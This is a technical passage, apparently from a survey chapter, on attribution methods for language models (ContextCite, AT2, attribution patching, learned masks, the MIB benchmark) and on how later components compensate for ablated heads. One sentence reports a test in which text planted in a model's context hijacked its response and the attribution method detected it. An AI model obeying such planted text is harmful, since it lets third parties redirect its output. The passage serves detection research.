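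Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here because $f$ is linear in each variable separately. Real networks are not, so integrated gradients also depend on how the model responds to partly present text, which never occurs in ordinary use. Shapley values use only passages that are fully present or absent, but computing them exactly requires running the model on every subset, which means 4,096 runs for 12 passages and about $3\times10^{29}$ for 98 sentences.

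Whether two parts interact can depend on the measure. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 50% without either passage, and each passage adds 2 to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The probability is then 88% with one passage and 98% with both. Deleting one passage lowers the probability by 10 percentage points and deleting both lowers it by 48, so the passages look partly redundant. The log-odds fall by 2 and 4, which shows no interaction.

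### Fitting scores to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects of many sources at once by deleting random groups of them. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and keep the response $R$ that the model gave with the full context.
2. Draw a random vector $v$ of $d$ zeros and ones, each equally likely, and delete every source with a 0.
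3. Run the model on the shortened prompt and compute $f(v)$, the probability of the original response.
4. Convert it to log-odds, $g(v) = \ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which suit a linear fit better because they have no upper or lower limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $n$ pairs of $v$ and $g(v)$.
6. Fit a linear model with LASSO, a regression that penalises the size of the weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j)-b-w^\top v_j\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

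The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. To explain one sentence of the response, the researcher keeps the preceding text of the response fixed and uses only the probability of that sentence.

The penalty sets most weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify it by showing that few sources usually matter, even in a long context. The penalty also lets them fit more weights than they have runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, they scored 98 sentences with 32 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

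In the bridge example, suppose the probability of the right year is 90% with at least one passage and 10% with neither, or 2.2 and −2.2 in log-odds. When the first passage is present, the log-odds are always 2.2. When it is absent, the second is present half the time, so the log-odds average 0. Without the penalty, each passage therefore gets a weight of 2.2, whereas its leave-one-out score is 0. The weights are also 2.2 if the model needs both passages, so ContextCite, like the Shapley value, cannot distinguish that case from one where either passage is enough.

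As the number of copies grows, the weights shrink faster than Shapley values. A passage makes a difference only in subsets that contain none of the other copies. If five passages state the year, the other four are missing from one-sixteenth of subsets, so each passage gets a sixteenth of the total change in log-odds, whereas the Shapley value would give it a fifth. All five are missing from only 1 in 32 subsets, or one run in the Antarctica example's budget. With ten copies, all are missing from only 1 in 1,024 subsets, and the fit would probably give every copy a score near zero.

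Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sources. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, across random deletions, between the response's actual probability and the sum of the remaining sources' scores. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on summaries and two question-answering tasks. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient size and text similarity. Average attention came close in Llama but did poorly in Phi.

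No method can beat leave-one-out on the drop for $k=1$, because leave-one-out measures that drop directly. ContextCite's advantage must come from larger groups, where it can credit sources that back each other up. The LDS also favours ContextCite somewhat, since the test uses the same kind of random deletion as the fit. In a more practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted text in the context that hijacked the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

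### Predicting deletions from attention

ContextCite needs a new set of runs for every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this with AT2, which learns once per model how attention relates to the effects of ablation. The score of source $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s_i),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. They choose the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ so that the summed scores of the sources left in the prompt correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the response under random ablations. A head whose attention has little to do with those effects gets a coefficient near zero.

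Training AT2's coefficients took 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs, about as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 responses. AT2 can then score a new response in less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Its scores were about as accurate as those of ContextCite with many ablations. This was also true in Phi-3.5-mini, where simply averaging attention over the heads again did poorly. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

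Attention weights are thus useful once ablations have shown which heads to rely on. But AT2 uses only direct attention from the response to a source, so it could underestimate the influence of a source whose information reached the response through other tokens.

### Estimating every leave-one-out effect at once

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, keep leave-one-out as the target but estimate it with a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the prompt. They first make deletion gradual. Each source $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted), and every head multiplies its attention to the source by $1-w_i$ before the attention weights are rescaled to sum to one. If $\phi(w)$ is the log-probability of the response and $e_i$ the vector that deletes only source $i$, a Taylor expansion around the full prompt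 gives

$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i} + T_{ii} + \cdots,$$

where $T$ is the matrix of second-order coefficients. One backward pass, the computation that yields gradients, provides the first-order terms for all sources. Computing the whole matrix $T$ would be too expensive, but leave-one-out needs only its diagonal. Liaw and colleagues draw a random vector $g$ whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and compute the product $Tg$ directly. The average of $g_i(Tg)_i$ over many draws is $T_{ii}$, because the other terms cancel out. (They use complex random numbers, which extend the idea to higher orders.) They compute the effect exactly for the few sources whose estimates would be the noisiest.

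The method needs on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs to reach an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly.

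In their small proof-of-concept experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question from 12 passages, only one of which contained the answer. They computed that passage's effect exactly and estimated the others with eight random vectors. The higher-order terms did shrink over the four orders they examined, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method. But they acknowledge that with 12 passages, deleting each one in turn may be faster.

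Estimating leave-one-out effects more accurately does not solve the problem of duplicates. In terms of $w$, the bridge example is $f = 1-w_1w_2$. Its only non-constant term is the interaction $w_1w_2$, which is off the diagonal, so even the exact leave-one-out effects are zero.

| Method | What it estimates | Runs for one response with $d$ sources |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of deleting each source alone | $d+1$ |
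| Exact Shapley value | Average contribution over all orders | $2^d$ |
| ContextCite | Average contribution to random subsets | 32 to 256 in the tests |
| AT2 | The same, predicted from attention | Under half a run, after 64,000 for training |
| Sketching | Effect of deleting each source alone | Depends on the precision, not on $d$; each run costs more |

### Attribution patching

Internal components raise the same problem on a larger scale. Even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections between components, and testing each by ablation takes a separate run for every prompt. Attribution patching approximates the effects of all these ablations using a single backward pass.

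Let $z$ be a component's normal output, $z'$ its replacement and $Y$ the output measure. To first order, the total effect of the ablation is the change in $z$ multiplied by the gradient of $Y$:

$$Y(z')-Y(z) \;\approx\; (z'-z)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial z}\bigg|_{z}.$$

One run on the original prompt gives $z$, one on a counterfactual prompt gives $z'$, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. For a connection, the researcher uses the same change in the sender's output but takes the gradient at the receiver's input.

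The estimate fails when $Y$ is nonlinear between $z$ and $z'$. Suppose $Y = \min(1, z)$, with a normal value of 3 and a replacement of 0. The ablation lowers $Y$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient over the whole path. The gradient is 1 for the third of the path below $z=1$ and 0 elsewhere, so the average is ⅓. Multiplying this by the change in $z$, −3, gives the correct effect of −1.

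This error is different from the one in the bridge example. There, the gradient of zero correctly estimated the effect of deleting one passage, but the effect of deleting both can't be inferred from that.

In practice, researchers blend the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts in only a few proportions, run the model on each blend, average the gradients at the component, and multiply the average by $z'-z$. Arora and colleagues point out that this is not mathematically correct for internal components. The correct version, called conductance, multiplies each gradient by the component's change from one blend to the next. The two versions agreed closely in their tests.

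The choice of points can matter much more. With five equal steps ending at the full prompt, each passage in the bridge example scores 0.4 instead of 0.5. With a single step, each scores 0 if the gradient is taken at the full prompt and 1 if it is taken at the empty one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that, in a standard software package, attribution patching takes the gradient at the original prompt, while integrated gradients with one step takes it at the counterfactual.

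Other methods change the backward pass. RelP, for instance, treats attention weights as constants, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. Olsson and colleagues' pattern-preserving ablation also left out this contribution. Its omission from RelP may partly explain why RelP's circuits overlapped so little with those from integrated gradients in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

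### Learning which parts to keep

Instead of scoring parts one at a time, a researcher can search for a set of parts that works well together. Mask learning gives each component $H$ a weight $\alpha_H$ between 0 and 1 and replaces its output with

$$\alpha_H\,z_H + (1-\alpha_H)\,z'_H,$$

where $z_H$ is what the component computes from its current input and $z'_H$ its value on the counterfactual prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to preserve the original answer, usually with a penalty for keeping too many components. The strength of the penalty determines how many survive, so covering a range of sizes requires many training runs.

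Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka attribution learns a single ranking for all sizes. It starts with a score $s_H = 0$ for every component and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random budget $k$ between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Set $\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the shift $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model on a pair of prompts with these weights.
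4. Change the scores by gradient descent to favour the original answer.

Because $c_k$ is the same for all components, a larger budget raises every weight without changing their order. With plain gradient descent, the first update is on average a form of integrated gradients that emphasizes the middle of the path most. Later updates differ from this form because each gradient is computed on a model whose other components are already partly ablated.

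Masks score redundant parts differently than the other methods do. With a budget of one, the two passages get weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If either passage is enough, $f = 1-\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is lowest when the weights are equal and highest when one weight is 1 and the other is 0. Any small difference between the weights then grows, so the mask keeps one passage and drops the other, although the two are interchangeable. If both are necessary, $f=\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is highest at equal weights, so the passages stay tied. A low rank can therefore mean either that a part has no effect or that another part already has the same effect.

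### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares such methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks include indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. A method scores every component or connection. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring fraction $k$, gives everything else its counterfactual value, and computes

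$$F(k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference of the circuit $C_k$, the full model $N$, or the model with everything ablated ($\varnothing$). It repeats this at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100%. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $F$, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 means that circuits of every size reproduce the model's logit difference.

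The table gives the CMD for three combinations of task and model. The last column gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for picking out the connections of a known circuit in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain it.

| Method and replacement value | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
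| Exact patching, counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Exact patching measures the effect of each connection directly, but its circuits in Qwen were much worse than those of the methods that approximate it, and it did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: they could only run exact patching on fewer examples, and measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. If either of two connections can compensate for the loss of the other, both get low scores and the circuit leaves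 out both. Interactions are probably not the whole explanation, because the learned mask is fitted over many connections at once and still wasn't the best method overall.

Counterfactual values produced better circuits than means or optimal constants on all three tasks in the table. Part of this advantage comes from the benchmark, which also ablates with counterfactual values. On the known circuit, means and optimal constants did slightly better.

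*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a 2025 competition on the benchmark. In 2026, Matryoshka attribution took first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits' logit difference was more than five times the full model's, measured from the fully ablated baseline. The mask has probably removed components that work against the right answer. That is a success if the goal is to find the parts that promote the answer, but the circuit is a poor description of what the whole model does. Small circuits also have little effect on CPR, because sizes below 10% make up only a tenth of the area.

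Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness, the share of prompts on which the circuit still favours the right answer, averaged with more weight on small circuits. They used it to compare methods on sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1 8B. On an addition task, Matryoshka attribution had a higher CPR than integrated gradients (4.02 against 0.90) but lower compactness (0.36 against 0.46). Drawing small budgets more often during training raised its compactness to 0.47 and lowered its CPR, so the training objective affects which method looks best.

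Mueller and colleagues did not include zero ablation in their comparison, but the formula for attribution patching shows how it can change a ranking. With $z'=0$, the estimate is $-z\cdot\partial Y/\partial z$, so a component gets credit for its whole output. Suppose head A outputs 2 on both the original and the counterfactual prompt, head B outputs 1 on the original and 0 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 1 for both heads. Counterfactual ablation gives effects of 0 for A and −1 for B, while zero ablation gives −2 and −1, which reverses their order. Li and Janson found such differences when they compared the two methods in GPT-2 small.

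### When two scores disagree

When two retrieved passages repeat the same false claim and a model includes it in its answer, three attribution methods can give different but compatible results. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of zero, which correctly predicts that deleting either one alone will not fix the answer. ContextCite gives both passages positive scores, which is more useful to someone who wants to correct every source of the error. A learned mask limited to one passage keeps just one of them, which is the right result for someone who wants the shortest prompt that gives the same answer.

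When two methods estimate the same quantity, a difference between their results reveals an error. Attribution patching approximates the effect of an ablation, so if the two give different effects for the same component, prompt and replacement value, the approximation is wrong. Researchers can therefore use gradients to choose candidates and then ablate those directly, although this will not recover components that the gradients missed. Arora and colleagues found that the results of weaker and stronger gradient methods differed mainly for MLPs and much less for attention heads, so the estimates for MLPs are good ones to check.

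Agreement with human judgement is another quantity that attribution scores can be tested against. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from fixed answers without writing text. They trained a linear probe, similar to AT2, to predict leave-one-out scores from attention, then tested how well it identified the evidence people had marked in 3,279 questions. In 20 of 24 models, the probe's top choice matched the marked evidence more often than leave-one-out's did, even though the probe was trained only on leave-one-out scores. It was also 33 to 36 times faster than leave-one-out and 68 to 88 times faster than ContextCite with 128 ablations.

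The two did about equally well on questions where removing one passage could change the model's prediction considerably. The probe did better on the rest, which included questions with duplicated evidence and questions the model could answer without the text. This is probably because the model still attends to a passage even when removing it would make no difference. The probe's high score for such a passage is wrong as a prediction of what deleting it would do, but a reader checking the answer would want to see the passage.

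## How later components compensate for an ablated one

If an attention head adds 2 logits to the right answer, ablating it often lowers that answer's logit by much less than 2. Without compensation, we would expect a drop of at least 2, and more if later components depended on the head. When the three name movers in GPT-2 small were ablated, for example, other heads took over their function.

Wang and colleagues called these other heads backup name movers because they did little on the indirect object prompts until the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the same heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so they are not only backups.

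### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a larger model on a different task. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP in turn at the final token, using values from 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the intact model's top token minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

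McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's direct contribution to this logit poorly predicted the damage from ablating the layer, except near the end of the network. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the direct contribution. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

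To measure the whole response, they added up the changes in all later layers. If $d_c$ is the direct contribution of layer $c$, the compensatory effect of ablating layer $k$ is

$$CE_k = \sum_{c \text{ after } k}\big(d_c^{\,\text{ablated}} - d_c^{\,\text{intact}}\big).$$

They then checked how well the ablated layer's direct contribution predicted this sum. The fit was best for attention layer 23, whose direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the logit it restored. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly added 2 logits would therefore lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6. Early layers contribute almost nothing directly, so there was little to restore, and after the last layers few components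 remain to respond.

### Taking over and erasing less

The compensatory effect combines two kinds of change. After the ablation, a later head can do more, or a late MLP that was lowering the answer's logit can lower it less. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a component whose normal output is $x = u$ and a later one that adds $f$, giving $y = x + f$.

- With erasure, $f = -x$. The result is 0 whether or not a researcher ablates $x$.
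- With a takeover, $f = 0$ as long as $x = u$, and $f = u$ if $x$ is missing. The result is $u$ either way.

Ablating $x$ has zero total effect under both erasure and takeover. That figure is accurate under erasure, because $x$ had no net influence on the intact run, but misleading under a takeover, because $x$ produced the entire result.

In real models, later components erase only part of what an earlier one writes. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This looks like 70% repair, although no other component has replaced the ablated one's contribution.

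Both kinds of change occur in Chinchilla, in proportions that depend on the depth of the ablated layer. When earlier layers were ablated, the attention response was larger than the MLP response. When layer 22 was ablated, the MLP response was the more predictable one, and when layer 23 was ablated, almost the whole response came from MLPs erasing less. The 92% figure therefore mostly reflects reduced erasure, even though it comes from the paper that named the Hydra effect.

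Rushing and Nanda traced part of the MLP response to individual neurons. They ablated a late head in Llama-7B and looked at the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. In over 40% of these cases, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution. The neurons that responded most had usually been suppressing the correct token, and suppressed it less after the ablation. Different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of tokens.

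### Measuring repair for a single head

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the part of the logit change that the head's own direct contribution does not explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

Self-repair is the total effect of an ablation minus its direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$. If the head was helping and the result is negative, later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

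One study resample-ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For many heads in the later layers, subsequent components compensated for the ablation on the tokens where the head had contributed most. This compensation was incomplete on average, so the correct token's logit still fell.

Repair varied widely around these averages, even for the same head. It could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, so that the ablation raised the right token's logit. For some heads in Pythia-410M that contributed substantially, the contribution on a token had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. The results were noisy even for single heads, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that McGrath and colleagues saw such weak relations because removing a whole layer is so drastic.

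Researchers searching for a circuit consider partial repair tolerable because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and these still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. However, uneven repair can cause heads near the cut-off to be wrongly included or excluded.

### Repair through normalisation

Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same input. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after these heads.

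Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ the scale by which normalisation divides it, and $w$ the unembedding direction of the right token, so that the logit is $r\cdot w/S$. The ablation changes the stream by $\delta$ and the scale to $S'$. Since $\Delta DE_{\text{head}} = \delta\cdot w/S$, the new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{r\cdot w+\delta\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit}+\Delta DE_{\text{head}}\big).$$

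Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

If a logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and ablating the head shrinks the stream slightly, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, then the first term is $0.02\times15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02\times(-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to everything the other components contributed.

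Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, probably because the head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the LayerNorm scale fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct contribution to it was positive. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the LayerNorm scale at its original value.

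How much this matters depends on the output measure. Suppose a rival token in the same example has a logit of 12, and the head does not affect it. After the ablation, the right token's logit is $1.02\times14.5 = 14.79$ and the rival's is $1.02\times12 = 12.24$. The gap between them has fallen by 0.45, from 3 to 2.55. Normalisation therefore offset 58% of the drop in the right token's logit, but 10% of the drop in the logit difference.

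Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They computed the share of a head's direct contribution that normalisation restored, capped at 0% and 100% for each token, which can differ from the share of self-repair. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and total repair is 0.3, restoring 30% of the contribution restores 0.15, or half of the repair. They present the number as a sign that the effect is real, not as a precise measurement.

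GPT-2 models without this mechanism offer a partial check. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the changing scale in GPT-2's LayerNorms with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. Loss on a filtered collection of general text was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best comparison model. In the resulting models $S/S'$ is always 1, so the formula reduces to $\Delta\text{logit} = \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ and normalisation cannot repair anything.

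They also compared each head's contribution at a fixed scale with the true change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output just before the final normalisation. The two differed on average by 49% of the true change in the original GPT-2 small and by 0% in the version without LayerNorm. The 49% comes entirely from the rescaling, which supports the view that normalisation's effect is too large to ignore. But this figure averages absolute errors over all heads, so it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and it leaves out any response from later heads and MLPs. Baroni and colleagues did not measure self-repair itself. Ablating heads in their models and letting later components respond would show how much self-repair remains.

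### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the heads that respond when name movers are ablated, lowers the logit of the correct name on the indirect object task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually complete explanation of this head. Its behaviour on ordinary text is more general. If earlier components predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, earlier components may predict "love" again after "All's fair in love and", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. An ablation that preserved only this behaviour kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the output.

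This compensates for the ablation without any backup head. Once the name movers are gone, nothing predicts the correct name strongly, so the head has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed when the name movers were ablated, and added up the changes. Head 10.7 and a similar one, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which do not suppress the answer beforehand and start to support it only after the ablation. Reduced suppression therefore explains a considerable part of the best-known case of backup behaviour in a language model.

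### Repair in models of different sizes

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same task and zeroed heads that retrieve the correct name. They measured how much of the lost logit difference weaker copy suppression, other heads and MLPs, and normalisation each restored. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing ten such heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, weaker copy suppression 0.32 and normalisation 0.14.

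They then compared six Pythia models. Removing the same number of heads would damage each model by a different amount, so they adjusted the ablation in each until the direct loss was about 0.8 logits. The values below are averages in logits over 2,000 new prompts. A negative actual loss means that the model favoured the right name more strongly after the ablation.

| Model | Direct loss | Weaker suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Actual loss | Share repaired |
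|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

Later components compensated for all of the damage in the three smaller models and about a third of it in the two largest. Weaker suppression accounted for most of the compensation at 410 million parameters but none at 1 billion, where other heads accounted for all of it. Normalisation played a small part throughout, as expected when measuring logit difference, because the models' normal margin was only 4 to 5 logits.

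The small totals for other heads in the large models are somewhat misleading, because backup heads still protect the answer in these models. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding the heads that had responded most helpfully at their normal outputs. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss rose by 0.30, from 0.58 to 0.88, although the other heads' net response was only 0.07. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.48 to 1.32, well above the direct loss. Changes in other heads may cancel much of the backup heads' contribution, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

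The experiment used one trained model per size and a single task, so the trend could have causes other than size. The trend recurred when Gupta and colleagues rounded the heads' weights to 4 bits instead of zeroing their outputs. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and in OPT, another model family, from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. So compensation is not just a reaction to the unnatural values that ablation inserts.

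These numbers don't contradict the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed whole layers, used factual prompts, and measured the top token's logit, so normalisation and general erasure can have a larger effect.

### Why models compensate

Compensation is puzzling because nothing ablates a model's heads in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which might train models to keep backup heads. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary, because they found compensation in a model trained without it. McDougall and colleagues likewise found copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Dropout could still increase compensation in models trained with it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one ablated name mover head in GPT-2 small increased during fine-tuning on the indirect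 object task, and suggests dropout as one possible cause. Testing this would require a comparison run without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues offer a related conjecture, which they call "natural dropout". A bad update during training might occasionally break a component, and a network that tolerates this would perform better. They give no direct evidence for the conjecture, and although it is consistent with the growth of repair during fine-tuning, so is almost any account in which models learn to compensate.

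Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference, the idea that each layer reduces the error left in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. Several heads could then be capable of the same correction, with the earliest one normally making it. If an ablation removes that head, the error stays in the stream and a later head corrects it. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to copy names. They also found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the output indicated that the correction had already been made.

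However, they observed informally that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of what models gain from repetition in random text, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 Medium and Large. These small losses could reflect repair, but they could also reflect redundancy, because large models have many induction heads and the others may already have been doing the same work in the intact run. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the remaining heads' contributions changed after the ablation.

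A more recent proposal is that most of the compensation was there all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied it. At strength $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ the value it takes on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at $\lambda = 0$ the midpoint. Within this range, the contribution of a later neuron or other direction $r$ was close to a straight line,

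$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.6$. The later neuron then contributes $-0.4$ in the normal run and $+0.2$ when the signal is removed. An ablation study would report 0.6 logits of repair and a neuron that had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it. But the neuron's contribution is the same linear function of the signal in both runs. In this example, "erasing less" (the rise from $-0.4$ to $0$) and "taking over" (the rise from $0$ to $+0.2$) are parts of the same linear response.

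Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of the direction's range. Rescaling by normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

The proposal may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because zeroing a neuron can be a very different intervention from one prompt to the next. If a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -5$, far past the value for the opposite answer. If the values are 3 and −3, the same ablation gives $\lambda = 0$.

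It is less clear how far this extends beyond true-or-false verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later directions because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, which made finding opposition more likely. On GPT-2 small's indirect object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. The law also describes how strongly a component responds, but not why training gave it a negative slope.

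Opposition between components seems common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the output of the one before it through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between adjacent outputs there was about −0.2. For unrelated vectors of the same dimension, even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero. As they scaled down the earlier layer's output, the reversal weakened almost in proportion. When they removed that output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing one.

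In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. The two families without the pattern, GPT-2 and Phi, both include dropout in their designs, which is further evidence that dropout isn't the general cause. But GPT-2 also has some of the best-documented self-repair, so corrections between adjacent layers can't be the only source of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response to a fully removed layer may come from a different mechanism.

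An experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that a fixed response does not explain all of the repair. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads, leaving it in place elsewhere. If backup heads responded directly to the missing signal, their contributions should have risen, but on average they stayed flat or fell slightly. They rose only after a full ablation, which also changes what other components compute. The copy-suppression heads did respond to the narrower cut. Direct opposition can therefore account for their part of the repair in Pythia, but the backup heads must be responding to some intermediate change, which Gupta and colleagues did not identify.

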